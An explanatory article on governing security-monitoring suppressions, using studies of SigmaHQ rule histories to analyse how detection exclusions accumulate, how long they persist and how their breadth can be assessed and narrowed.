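# Governing detection suppressions: scope, expiry and audit trails

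## What is a detection suppression, and what does governing one involve?

A detection suppression is an instruction to a security monitoring system not to raise alerts in specified circumstances. Security teams write suppressions because their systems raise far more alerts than people can investigate, and most of those alerts concern ordinary work, such as a backup program reading a disk or an administrator running a script. But a suppression also blocks alerts about any attack that fits its circumstances, whether by chance or because the attacker arranged it. Governing suppressions means controlling how broad they are, who decides on them, how long they last and what records are kept of them.

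### Alerts, and why most of them are harmless

A security operations centre is the in-house or hired team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. The computers log events such as a program starting, a user logging in or a file changing. There are too many records for people to read, so the centre runs detection rules, which are standing queries over the logs. When a record or set of records matches a rule, the system queues an alert, and an analyst decides whether it points to an attack.

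Centres rarely let outsiders count the alerts in that queue. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115 million network alerts collected over four years at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Between 24,000 and 134,000 arrived each day. The security team had nine members, so even the low figure comes to about 2,700 alerts a day for each of them, although the centre handled some alerts automatically from 2020. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were related to successful attacks, and at least 27 per cent came from failed attempts. Another 49 per cent were what the paper calls benign triggers, in which the rule matched the activity it was written to detect, but the organisation had a business reason for that activity. Typically, an old system might still need an outdated version of Java. For an analyst deciding what to suppress,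 benign triggers and mistaken matches both count as false positives, meaning alerts on activity that turns out to be harmless. The percentages come from one unusually open research network and would differ at a bank.

The imbalance itself would not go away, because it follows from how rare attacks are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the arithmetic for a small installation that writes a million log records a day. Suppose it suffers two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, so that 20 records in the million are malicious. Now take a detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags just one harmless record in a thousand. It raises 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. With *I* for a malicious record and *A* for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is true:

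$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}=\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.001}\approx 0.02$$

So about 2 per cent of the alarms are true. To raise that share to two thirds, the detector can flag only one harmless record in 100,000. Catching more attacks makes little difference. At that rate, even if the detector misses 30 per cent of malicious records, 58 per cent of its alarms are true. The inputs are old assumptions, but the result depends only on the proportions.

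Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. Yang and colleagues point to the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team missed alerts that the system had raised. Leaving a noisy rule unsuppressed therefore carries a risk, as suppressing it does.

### One rule and one exclusion

Many detection rules exist in Sigma, an open text format that software translates into the query language of whichever monitoring product a team uses. The largest public collection, SigmaHQ, is the subject of a study by Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, who use one of its rules to show how an exclusion works. The rule concerns scheduled tasks, the jobs that Windows runs on a timetable. An intruder might delete the ones that belong to the antivirus program Defender. Cut down to two of its seven task names, the rule looked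 like this:

```yaml
detection:
  selection:
    EventID:
      - 4699    # someone deleted a task
      - 4701    # someone disabled a task
    TaskName|contains:
      - '\Windows\Windows Defender\'
      - '\Windows\BitLocker'
  condition: selection
```

A record must match every field in the selection, but only one of the values listed under each field. The rule therefore raises an alert when a record reports a deleted or disabled task *and* the task's name contains one of the listed strings. The last line makes the selection the rule's only condition.

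It turned out that Defender removes and re-adds its own tasks during upgrades, and every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 the maintainer Florian Roth added a second block and changed the last line:

```yaml
  filter:
    SubjectUserName|endswith: '$'
  condition: selection and not filter
```

The rule raises an alert when a record matches the selection but not the filter. The filter matches any record in which the acting account's name ends in a dollar sign, which marks a machine account. The rule therefore alerts an analyst when an employee's account deletes a Defender task, but not when the machine's own account does.

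This is an exclusion, a suppression written as a condition on a rule. The edit is tiny and leaves the selection unchanged, but it is wider than the reason for it. In the comment, the maintainer mentions only Defender upgrades, but the filter covers every task on the list, including those of BitLocker, the Windows disk-encryption tool. An intruder in control of the machine account could disable the BitLocker tasks too without triggering this rule.

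Exclusions of this kind are routine. *Rules*, from the makers of the monitoring platform Wazuh, calls "selection and not filter" the standard pattern for reducing false positives. Dhananjeyan and U found at least one filter block in 653 of the 3,110 rules in SigmaHQ's main set, about one in five.

### Where a suppression can act

Vendors define "suppression" differently. In Splunk's security product, a suppression hides alerts that the system has already stored. Elastic, another maker of monitoring software, uses "alert suppression" for hiding repeated alerts. Dhananjeyan and U use the word only for changes to a rule's text. The term is broadest in Google's *Configure alert suppression*, where it covers exclusions, the hiding of repeats and several other measures. The broad sense is the useful one for governance, because any of these measures can keep a rule's match from reaching an analyst.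 How much evidence each measure leaves depends on where it acts between the log record and the analyst.

| Measure | Where it acts | What remains afterwards | Does it end by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | In the rule's query, or just after a match | The log record, if the organisation keeps it, but no alert | Not unless someone sets an expiry date |
| Shared exception list | At the same point, for every linked rule | The log record, if the organisation keeps it, but no alert | Not unless someone sets an expiry date |
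| Throttling | After the first alert | One alert for each group of repeats | Yes, when the time window closes |
| Automatic closing | As or after the system creates the alert | A closed alert that people can search for | Depends on the product |
| Muted notifications | After the system stores the alert | An open alert on the analyst's screen | Yes |

Exclusions act earliest of all suppressions and leave the least evidence. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* warns that an investigator checking whether an excluded event took place will find no alert and must search the source logs, so it recommends exclusions only for activity that is never relevant. Security Onion, a monitoring platform, gives its users a good example. An organisation's nightly vulnerability scan, which probes its own machines for weaknesses, keeps triggering a rule about connections to a decoy web server. The filter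 specifies only the scanner's network address.

A scanner like that can trigger dozens of rules, and copying the exclusion into each one is tedious. Elastic's *Create and manage shared exception lists* describes a single list of exclusions that a team can link to multiple rules. Sigma's specification added something similar in August 2024, with filters that are separate from the rules they modify. But one careless entry can then narrow every linked rule at once.

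Throttling hides less than exclusion does, because the first alert gets through. In Elastic's version, described in *Suppress detection alerts*, the team picks one or more fields, such as the machine's name, and the system raises one alert for all matching events that share the same values within a set period. If that period is an hour, a compromised machine that matches a rule every five minutes produces one alert an hour instead of twelve. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules without throttling cause analysts significantly more unnecessary work. But Google sets no upper limit on the throttling period, so a team could throttle a rule for a year, which is close to excluding it.

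With automatic closing, the alert is still created, but software then closes it. Microsoft offers this in Sentinel, its monitoring product, through automation rules that close matching incidents (alerts opened as cases) and record a reason. These rules expire after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a later time. Secureworks' *Detection Suppression Rules* describes a version that marks an alert as resolved as soon as it is created, which prevents automated responses such as cutting a machine off from the network. The alert stays searchable, but Secureworks' own analysts will not look at it. Splunk's suppressions also belong in this group because they hide stored alerts from the main page without deleting them.

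Muting notifications is the mildest measure. Elastic's "snooze" pauses a rule's emails, chat messages and ticket creation for a set time, for instance during planned maintenance, while alerts still accumulate in the queue. Analysts who watch the queue will still see those alerts, but if a team works from tickets, a snooze is in effect a suppression because the rule creates no tickets until the snooze ends.

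### Why teams reach for the exclusion

Dhananjeyan and U find each alternative to excluding events from a noisy rule worse or unavailable. Security teams seldom have the authority to stop the harmless activity that triggers the rule. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes work and fresh testing, and may be impossible if nothing in the log record distinguishes the harmless case from the hostile one. Lowering the rule's severity leaves just as many alerts in the queue, and deleting the rule gives up everything it could have caught. An exclusion takes a few lines and preserves the rest of the rule.

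That claim is argued rather than measured, but it fits the data from Yang and colleagues, in which nearly half of the alerts were benign triggers, where the rule had no error to correct. The rules lacked local knowledge, and an exclusion is a natural place to put it. Elastic makes a similar distinction. If a rule matches activity that would be unremarkable anywhere, its author should fix the query. If the rule correctly describes a suspicious pattern that one known system in the organisation also produces, the team should add an exclusion. Elastic's example is a server that installs software across a company every night by creating services on remote machines. Attackers do that too, so the rule is right to match it, and the exclusion names both the server's address and its service account.

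*Ruling the Unruly* reports that rules which match a general characteristic of malicious behaviour create significantly more work than specific ones, although rule writers choose them because they are thought to catch more variants. Rewriting such a rule to be specific enough to produce few alerts may lose some of those variants everywhere the rule runs, whereas an exclusion stops detection only in the case it describes.

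Someone adds an exclusion to stop noise that is bothering them that day. Nobody is responsible for removing it later, and doing so requires knowing why it was added and whether that reason still holds. Most exclusions therefore stay in place, often for years.

### The controls, and who now writes the proposals

Governance is a set of controls on that sequence. Narrow scope means a suppression covers only the rules, machines, accounts, values and times behind the noise; in the scheduled-task rule, the filter would have named Defender's tasks as well as the machine account. A recorded justification states which harmless activity caused the alerts and what evidence shows it was harmless. Approval means a second person reviews the proposal and can refuse it. Expiry sets a date or event after which the suppression stops working unless someone renews it. Re-review is a later decision to keep, narrow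 or remove a suppression that is still in force. The audit trail is a lasting record of who or what proposed, approved and applied each change, why, and with what effect.

Roth's exclusion meets some of these. A comment beside the filter gives the reason, and anyone can see who made the change and when because SigmaHQ keeps its rules under version control. But Dhananjeyan and U found no condition in the rule or the repository for reconsidering the exclusion.

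These practices developed when people wrote exclusions by hand, but language models have begun to write some of them. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a published set of instructions for an AI agent, leaves the analyst little to do. The analyst reports that an alert about remote-support software concerned authorised use. The agent then adds an exclusion for that program, user and machine, summarises the reason, and opens a request to add the change to the rule files. The document is a worked example and reports no results from a real security operations centre, but parts of the workflow are appearing in commercial products. Google's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* describes an agent that generates detection rules. Elastic gives its alert-triage agents the verdicts that analysts reached on the same rule over the previous 30 days, which is also the evidence one would want when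 proposing an exclusion.

The exclusion in the worked example is narrower than many that people write. The difficulty is the number of exclusions that need review. An analyst writes an exclusion when a rule has become a nuisance, while an agent can draft one after every case that closes as harmless. Somebody still has to check that the activity behind each draft was harmless and that the condition covers only that activity.

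## What happens to exclusions when nothing makes anyone revisit them?

Most exclusions stay in force, so the person who approves one is usually the last to consider it. In the one large collection of rules where researchers have counted, maintainers added exclusions about five times as often as they removed them, and an exclusion that lasted one year had roughly a 96 per cent chance of lasting three.

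The count comes from Dhananjeyan and U, whose work on SigmaHQ supplied the scheduled-task example. Companies rarely share their detection rules, because the rules reveal what the security team can and cannot see. SigmaHQ's public edit history, which goes back to December 2016, is an exception.

### Finding exclusions in nine years of edits

Maintainers do not label edits as suppressions, so Dhananjeyan and U had to infer which edits were suppressions from the text of the rules. They started from rule histories that Long and Evans (2026) had assembled for *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. These histories follow each rule through renames, moves and splits. Of 4,204 Sigma rules, 2,355 had at least one change to their detection logic, for a total of 8,234 revisions.

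For each revision, a program compares the old and new versions on three counts. $E_p$ is the number of distinct conditions in the rule's exclusions, $E_v$ is the number of values listed inside those conditions, and $S_p$ is the number of conditions that select events in the first place. A revision is a suppression if the exclusions grew and the selection did not:

$$\big(\Delta E_p>0\ \text{ or }\ (\Delta E_p=0\ \text{and}\ \Delta E_v>0)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \Delta S_p\le 0$$

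Roth's edit to the scheduled-task rule qualifies, because $E_p$ rose from zero to one while $S_p$ stayed at two.

The program needs $E_v$ because maintainers often extend an exclusion that already exists. Windows holds login credentials in the memory of a process named LSASS, and one SigmaHQ rule alerts when another program accesses that memory. In November 2021 Roth stopped the rule from alerting on a Windows program, `taskhostw.exe`, by adding one line to a list of three excluded programs, the only change to the file. Of the 1,642 suppressions in the study, 503 (31 per cent) were of this kind. Software that compares only the conditions in two versions and how they combine finds no difference, and a reviewer skimming for new filter blocks could easily miss the added line.

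The condition on $S_p$ keeps the program from counting a widened rule as a narrowed one. In one revision, a maintainer extended a rule to another type of event and added an exclusion to stop the new part from firing on empty fields, so the exclusions grew only because the rule covered more.

This safeguard can fail because $S_p$ counts conditions and ignores the values inside them. Long and Evans describe a Sigma rule that looks for Windows tools running under false names. In a single revision, its maintainers added PowerShell 7 to the list of tools to look for and its proper filename to the list of exclusions. Both lists grew inside existing conditions, so the revision meets the definition of a suppression even though the rule gained a new target.

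Dhananjeyan and U describe errors in the opposite direction. If a maintainer replaces two excluded programs with a wildcard covering their whole directory, the program records a relaxation because the exclusion contains fewer values, even though it is now wider. They conclude that their ratio of additions to withdrawals is a minimum. The PowerShell case makes that doubtful, although the hand check gives some idea of how often the program is wrong.

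### How accurate the count is

Dhananjeyan labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the program's verdicts or the maintainers' explanations. The program had classed 66 of them as suppressions. Dhananjeyan could reach a decision on 58 of those and agreed with the program on 48, a precision of 0.828. At that rate, about 1,359 of the 1,642 suppressions in the whole collection are real. Even if every recorded withdrawal is genuine, additions still outnumber withdrawals by more than four to one.

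Recall, the share of real suppressions that the program found, is less certain. Of the 54 revisions that the program had not classed as suppressions, Dhananjeyan could decide 35 and found four that the program had missed. Three of the four were among nine rewrites with no net change in the exclusions, and the full collection has 354 such rewrites. Scaling up each group's misses to the full collection gives about 133 missed suppressions and a recall of about 0.911.

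But the exclusions did not change in 5,861 of the 8,234 revisions, and the estimate for this group rests on 13 decided cases with no misses. A single miss among them would have added about 450 to the estimated total and lowered recall to about 0.70. There was also only one rater, who discussed 15 of the 120 cases with an AI assistant. Missed suppressions would make the accumulation larger than reported, so low recall would not weaken the main finding.

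### How long exclusions last

The program found 1,642 suppressions and 304 withdrawals, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The imbalance is spread across many rules. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended the period with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. The ratio is still 4.9 to 1 without the 20 busiest days, so a few days of mass editing don't explain it. The collection grew over those years, but the exclusions grew faster. At first maintainers had added a net total of less than one exclusion for every ten rules, and by 2026 they had added nearly six for every ten.

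Rules often gain exclusions long after they have settled in. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion, while 24 per cent of exclusions were added within 90 days of the rule's creation.

Measuring how long exclusions last is awkward because most of them have not ended. If an exclusion from early 2025 was still in force in April 2026, it has lasted at least a year, and nobody knows how much longer it will go on. An average of completed lifetimes would leave out exactly the exclusions that last. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Dhananjeyan and U use the standard medical solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

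$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of exclusions that survive to age $t$, $d_i$ is the number removed at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still in force and under observation just before that age. Suppose a study follows ten exclusions. Someone removes one at two months, which leaves a share of 0.9. Four others are only six months old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation at that age. Someone removes one of the remaining five at twelve months, so the estimate for one year is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The raw share still in place is 0.8, which is too high because it counts the four young exclusions as having lasted the year.

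The study could measure the lifetimes of 1,584 exclusions in SigmaHQ, 203 of which were removed. The estimated share still in force was 96.6 per cent after one month, 93.3 per cent after six months, 89.9 per cent after one year and 86.7 per cent after three years. The median follow-up was about three and a half years, so the share does not level off merely because the exclusions were young.

When maintainers removed an exclusion, they usually did so early. About 52 per cent of removals came within six months and 76 per cent within a year, and almost none came after two years.

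The study's method of dating removals exaggerates this pattern. It treats an exclusion as removed when the rule's exclusion counts fall back to their level before someone added it, without checking which exclusion was removed. If a rule gains exclusion A in 2020 and exclusion B in 2024, and a maintainer deletes A in 2025, the count falls from two to one, which was the level before B but not before A. The study then records B as removed after one year and A as still in force. Dhananjeyan and U point out that such errors make exclusions look shorter-lived than they are, so they regard the three-year figure as a lower bound. But the errors also credit removals to the newest exclusion in a rule, so some of the apparent early removals may really have been late ones.

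### Exclusions on rules with no backup

An exclusion does more harm if no other rule covers the same kind of attack. To test whether maintainers took this into account, Dhananjeyan and U used the labels that tie Sigma rules to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE. The rules cover 329 techniques, 84 of which have only one rule.

Exclusions on sole-coverage rules lasted about as long as those on rules with backup. Of the 71 exclusions on sole-coverage rules, 63 (89 per cent) were still in force, compared with 86 per cent of the 1,268 on rules with backup. A log-rank test, which compares two survival curves over their whole length, gave p = 0.49, meaning that if the groups behaved alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

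The data show no sign that maintainers return sooner to the exclusions that matter most, but the numbers are too small to establish Dhananjeyan and U's conclusion that nothing in the process gives weight to consequences. Only eight of the 71 exclusions were removed, compared with about ten expected at the other group's rate, and with so few removals the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The labels are also unreliable, because rule authors assign them and nobody checks them. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that important exclusions get special care without a process to ensure it.

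### The placeholder that nobody replaced

For example, one rule in the study alerts when a program loads `vss_ps.dll`, a library for working with shadow copies. These are disk snapshots that Windows can keep so that users can restore lost files, and ransomware typically destroys them before it encrypts anything. Backup software also loads the library, so the rule is noisy.

Over the years the rule gained 27 exclusions, and 24 of them remain. Maintainers removed the other three without reconsidering them. In June 2022, for instance, they deleted an exclusion for `dismhost.exe` and on the same day added one for `\dismhost.exe`, which has the same purpose. The program nonetheless recorded such changes as relaxations.

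For the first fifteen months, every exclusion named a particular program. On 31 October 2022, the maintainers excluded three directory trees, including `C:\Program Files\` and its counterpart for 32-bit software, where most Windows applications are installed. From then on, no program in those directories could trigger the alert. An intruder needs administrator rights to put a program there, but already needs them to delete shadow copies.

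The maintainers knew that excluding the whole "Program Files" folder was too broad. In a comment beside the filter, they told anyone deploying the rule to replace the folder with the exact applications that need the exclusion, such as their backup software. Three and a half years later, the public rule still had the placeholder. Some organisations may have replaced it in their own copies, which the repository would not show. Any organisation that deploys the rule as published excludes the whole directory.

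### Rules change while their exclusions remain

Long and Evans portray the same rules as less settled. They studied the Sigma histories together with 2,655 rules from Splunk's public collection, 6,859 in all, and found that maintainers had revised the detection logic of about 56 per cent. They then used GPT-5, a language model, to compare successive versions and classify the purpose of each change. It classified 41.3 per cent of the Sigma changes as widening coverage, 30.2 per cent as reducing false positives and 12 per cent as doing both, while the purpose of the rest was unclear. Among the rules whose detection logic had changed, roughly 30 per cent in Sigma and 26 per cent in the Splunk collection had alternated between widening and narrowing.

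This contradicts the idea that whole rules only get narrower. But a maintainer can widen a rule by adding something new to detect while leaving every exclusion in place. One of the Splunk rules looks for signs of an intruder using PowerShell to move between machines. Its maintainers didn't change it for ten quarters, then excluded activity from the directory of a Microsoft software-deployment tool. Seven quarters later, they rewrote most of the rule but kept the exclusion.

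Long and Evans also provide a rough benchmark for normal turnover in rule text. In Sigma, 23.5 per cent of revisions added a condition to a group in which every condition must hold, and 24.6 per cent removed one. These shares are close partly because many of the revisions swapped one condition for another. Additions and removals of exclusions are nowhere near as balanced, and the difference is hard to attribute to people rarely editing old rules.

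When a maintainer changed a Sigma rule's structure and the next revision changed it back, the reported median delay was 114.5 hours, or just under five days. This doesn't show that mistakes are usually corrected quickly, because the median covers only changes that someone reversed, which occurred in 216 of the 2,355 revised rules. It leaves out, for example, a rule that somebody narrowed in 2021 and nobody touched again.

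### Why nobody goes back

Dhananjeyan and U propose that exclusions go unreviewed because people review a detection rule when it raises an alert. An exclusion stops alerts for one kind of activity, so nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the exclusion is still right. Meanwhile, the rule keeps alerting on other activity and appears to be working normally.

They offer this mechanism as one that fits the data, but they did not measure it. The early removals fit because people might still remember a recent exclusion or notice it while reviewing related changes. The result on sole coverage fits too, since someone working through a queue of alerts cannot tell which missing alerts would have mattered. But both findings are weaker evidence for the mechanism than they first appear, because neglect would also explain them, since removing an exclusion is nobody's job.

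The best measured support comes from a different kind of rule. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied a company that monitors the networks of hundreds of clients. They matched changes in its network detection rules with the alerts and investigations that the rules had produced. For the rules that the company wrote itself, the number of changes depended heavily on what each rule had been doing:

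| What the in-house rule had produced | Average updates affecting detection, per rule |
|---|---|
| No alerts | 0.44 |
| Alerts, but no investigations | 1.29 |
| Investigations that all found something real | 0.88 |
| At least one investigation that proved to be a false positive | 1.74 |

Rules that wasted analysts' time received about twice as many updates as rules whose investigations had all been worthwhile, and about four times as many as silent rules. Staff told Vermeer and colleagues that they updated rules when they had nothing else to do or when a rule raised too many alerts. One of them said that if a rule doesn't flood the queue or slow the system, "there's no process to evict this rule".

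So attention follows noise, as the explanation requires. The study does not test the explanation itself, because a rule that never fires differs from a noisy rule with one silenced part. People do open the noisy rule from time to time and could review its exclusions then, but the SigmaHQ record suggests that they seldom do. Long and Evans found a median gap of only 32 days between successive false-positive fixes to a Sigma rule, against 125 days between successive widenings, so maintainers often returned to the file within weeks to deal with more noise.

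Interviews suggest why missed attacks put so little pressure in the other direction. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage network rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Rule writers got limited feedback from analysts, often only after a flood of false positives, and heard almost nothing about attacks the rules had missed.

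*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports similar evidence from a survey of 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Asked whether the tools often missed attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The sample is tiny, but these answers are what one would expect if people see every false alarm and hardly any of the misses. The paper also notes that some centres assess analysts by how many tickets they close, which gives analysts little reason to revisit an old exclusion that keeps tickets away.

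### Suppression that the SigmaHQ record cannot show

Dhananjeyan and U cite the *Alert Alchemy* interviews as evidence that teams add exclusions routinely and rarely revisit them. The interviews support this only indirectly, because they cover rule management in general. Teams usually switched off noisy rules bought from outside suppliers, because the supplier's next update would overwrite any edit and the interviewees thought that tuning each rule cost too much. Similarly, *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that centres commonly disable external rules and seldom rework them after reports of false positives.

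One milder option is to treat a rule as informational. The commercial centre in *Ruling the Unruly* did this with about 9,000 of its 290,000 rules, some of them because they had very high false-positive rates. Analysts there consult the alerts from these rules when they are searching for threats or already investigating something else.

This limits what SigmaHQ can show about a working security centre. Switching a rule off suppresses far more than an exclusion would, yet it leaves no trace in a public repository and may leave little inside the company. Analysts at the monitoring company in *Ruling the Rules* sometimes suppressed a rule by hand during a flood of false positives, but the data the company gave the researchers did not show which commercial rules they had suppressed.

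SigmaHQ's maintainers are also unusual in that they respond to reports from many organisations and do not run the systems their rules protect. A company's own team may revisit exclusions more often, because it knows its software and can ask the backup administrator whether an exclusion is still necessary, or less often, because it has no outside contributors reading its rules. No study has followed exclusions inside a company for long enough to show which is the case.

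The SigmaHQ figures do give a good picture of the exclusions that other organisations inherit. Many security products and teams take rules from SigmaHQ. If maintainers add an exclusion because of one company's software, every organisation that installs the updated rule receives it, including those that have never run that software. Those organisations gain nothing from the exclusion, and an attacker can read it in the public file. Dhananjeyan and U advise organisations to treat importing a rule as the last review its exclusions will get.

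### An old exclusion can still be right

An old exclusion can still be correct. Defender may still remove and re-add its scheduled tasks at every upgrade, in which case Roth's exclusion is as justified now as it was in December 2022. If most exclusions describe permanent facts about common software, good maintenance would leave most of them in place.

The rule text does not show how many exclusions are like that. In the hand check, Dhananjeyan could not tell whether 27 of the 120 revisions had narrowed the rule at all, which is a simpler question than whether the excluded activity is still harmless. Judging harmlessness requires logs from a network where the rule runs, and the study observed no such network. It also observed no attackers, so it does not show whether anyone has used one of these exclusions to avoid detection.

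A company could answer part of the question by running its old exclusions against recent logs. Some would match nothing, perhaps because the software that prompted them is gone, and the team could delete those without bringing back any noise. The others would return events that had been kept out of the alert queue, which an analyst could then examine.

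## How narrow should an exclusion be, and how can that be checked?

An exclusion should cover the harmless activity that prompted it and as little else as possible, without being so narrow that every software update forces a rewrite. A team can check much of this before the exclusion takes effect by reading its conditions and running it against old alerts and recorded attacks. These checks are good at finding exclusions that are too broad, but passing them is weak evidence that an exclusion is safe, because the attacks it might hide are rare.

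### What an exclusion can limit

Suppose a company runs the shadow-copy rule whose public version excludes all of `C:\Program Files\`. The company has removed that placeholder exclusion, and now its backup program keeps triggering the rule. The team wants to exclude the backup program and has to decide how narrow the exclusion should be.

The narrowest choice of rules is the single rule raising the alerts, though many products make it easy to include more. Google's console can apply one exclusion to several Google-supplied rules, but to only one of the customer's own rules at a time. Secureworks can create suppressions that apply to all its customers, usually to stop a flood of alerts until it corrects the rule causing them.

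Microsoft lets an exclusion apply to one device, several devices, a device group, a user or the whole organisation. The backup program runs on two file servers, so the exclusion should name those two. A device group is more convenient, but any server added to it later will inherit the exclusion without anyone deciding that it should.

The values in an exclusion matter just as much. An exclusion can require an exact value, or it can accept any value that begins with, ends with or contains a piece of text. In SigmaHQ, a fifth of the excluded values for command lines (the typed instructions that start a program) have fewer than eight characters. Dhananjeyan and U caution against judging values by length, even though short ones look dangerous. For example, if a rule detects a command written without a space, an exclusion for the version with the space is short but exactly right.

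An exclusion can also apply only at certain times. Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0* lists modifiers that extract the hour or the day from a timestamp, so a filter could cover only the hours of the nightly backup. An end date is a separate limit. Google's exclusions have no expiry setting, but *Manage rule exclusions* describes a workaround that uses a condition to match only events before a chosen date.

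### AND narrows, OR widens

An exclusion gets narrower with each condition added with AND, because an event must meet all of them to be excluded, and wider with each condition added with OR, because meeting any one is enough.

Say the rule raised 500 alerts last month. The backup program caused 400 of them, one file server produced 300, and 250 were in both groups. An exclusion that matches the program AND the server removes 250 alerts. An exclusion that matches the program OR the server removes 400 + 300 − 250 = 450, including 50 from other programs on the server.

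The difference is easy to miss on the screen. In Google's form, several values typed into one row mean OR, while a new conditional statement means AND. In Sigma, AND joins the fields inside a filter block and OR joins the values listed under one field. Separate blocks also behave like OR, because each one is an exclusion in its own right. This filter covers the backup program only when it runs under its own account:

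```yaml
  filter_backup:
    Image: 'C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\agent.exe'
    User: 'CORP\svc-backup'
  condition: selection and not 1 of filter_*
```

The next version has the same two conditions and the same last line:

```yaml
  filter_program:
    Image: 'C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\agent.exe'
  filter_account:
    User: 'CORP\svc-backup'
  condition: selection and not 1 of filter_*
```

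It excludes everything the account runs, as well as the program when any other account runs it. Under the last line, the system raises no alert if any block whose name starts with `filter_` matches. Dhananjeyan and U note that mature Sigma rules often use this wildcard, which lets a maintainer add another block without changing the condition line.

Joining conditions with AND is more complicated when an alert is built from several events. An alert might involve a particular user at first and a particular machine an hour later. Secureworks would not suppress this alert under a rule for that user and machine, because the two did not occur together, but a search of finished alerts for the same two conditions would find it. This mismatch is safer than the reverse because the analyst still gets the alert.

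Some vendors' examples use only one condition. Elastic's *Tune detection rules* suggests an exception for the name of a server, program or user when the activity is authorised, such as a security test. An exception for the server's name alone makes the rule ignore everything on that server that it was written to catch. Elastic urges more care, though, with rules that ordinary user activity sets off, where an exception could let malware go unnoticed.

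### From a whole directory to one program

The company's exclusion can start as broad as the public placeholder and narrow in four steps. The table shows what activity each step allows the rule to detect again, ignoring the rule's other exclusions.

| The exclusion covers | The rule alerts when the library is loaded by |
|---|---|
| Every program under `C:\Program Files\` | Programs installed anywhere else |
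| Every program in the `ExampleBackup` folder | The above, and all other applications in `C:\Program Files\` |
| Only `agent.exe` in that folder | The above, and any other file in the backup folder |
| Only `agent.exe`, on the two file servers | The above, and `agent.exe` on any other machine |
| Only `agent.exe`, on the two file servers, under `svc-backup` | The above, and `agent.exe` on those servers under any other account |

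The first step narrows the exclusion the most, because it reduces it from every installed application to one. The last two steps need logs that record the machine and the account. Even with the narrowest exclusion, the rule will miss any misuse of the backup program on those servers under its own account. Backup software routinely manages shadow copies, so an intruder who controlled it could do real damage there, and the team would need another rule to detect it.

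Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions* gives similar advice about files that its antivirus program should skip. It warns against excluding an application's whole folder under `C:\Program Files\`, and against giving only a filename, because malware may have the same name as a trusted file. It recommends giving the file's full path. Antivirus exclusions stop a scan rather than an alert, but the same reasoning applies. Secureworks likewise recommends that an exclusion for an authorised program identify both the program and the machine.

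### Breadth and anchor

Dhananjeyan and U propose two tests that require only the text of the rule. The first, breadth, is whether an excluded value names one specific file or covers a directory tree or a pattern with several wildcards. The second, the anchor, is what someone would need to control to satisfy the exclusion. An intruder can match a bare filename without special rights, but matching a program in a protected system directory requires permission to write there, which normally means administrator rights. This matters in practice because researchers have shown on a live company network that gaps in widely used rules can be exploited.

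The study applied both tests to the 5,336 file paths and filenames in the exclusions that maintainers had added to SigmaHQ rules:

| | Names a specific file | Covers a directory tree or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no special rights | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Needs write access to a protected directory | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5 per cent fit none of the four groups.

Dhananjeyan and U would begin a review with the 657 values, 12.3 per cent of the collection, that are broad and need no special rights. They would leave alone the 984 that name one file in a protected directory. At five minutes per value, reviewing the 657 would take about 55 hours and reviewing the whole collection about 445. A program can identify the 657 from the rule text and apply the same tests to a new exclusion before anyone approves it.

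The rest are harder to rank. The largest group, about half of all the values, needs no special rights, but each value gives an intruder only one filename to use. Another 708 values cover whole directory trees in protected locations, which require administrator rights. That requirement is an obstacle for many attacks, but not for those that need administrator rights anyway, such as deleting shadow copies. If a rule detects such an attack, a broad exclusion in a protected directory belongs near the top of the list.

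The values that the study would leave alone also need review. For years Microsoft told customers to exclude certain folders and programs from virus scans on their Exchange mail servers. Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) withdrew some of that advice because the exclusions could hide backdoors and web shells, which are scripts that let an intruder control a server remotely. One of the withdrawn exclusions named PowerShell by its full path in a protected system directory. It would pass both tests, since it names a single file that only an administrator can replace. But an intruder doesn't need to replace PowerShell, because it is already installed and runs whatever commands its user enters. The anchor test measures only how hard it is to put a file at the excluded path, not what the program already there can do.

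A simple remedy is to compare the 984 values with a list of programs that attackers are known to use. Microsoft publishes such a list, with nearly 40 entries including PowerShell, Excel and Outlook, and advises against excluding any of them from scans.

The tests can also make an exclusion look worse than it is, because they classify each value separately. A bare filename is much less of a problem if the same filter also requires a particular server and account. Dhananjeyan and U acknowledge an example in the shadow-copy rule, where many of the excluded filenames apply only to programs under `C:\Windows\`, a condition their data do not show. Some of the 5,336 values are also no longer in the rules. A team using this method should therefore treat the 657 as places to look first and read the whole filter before changing anything.

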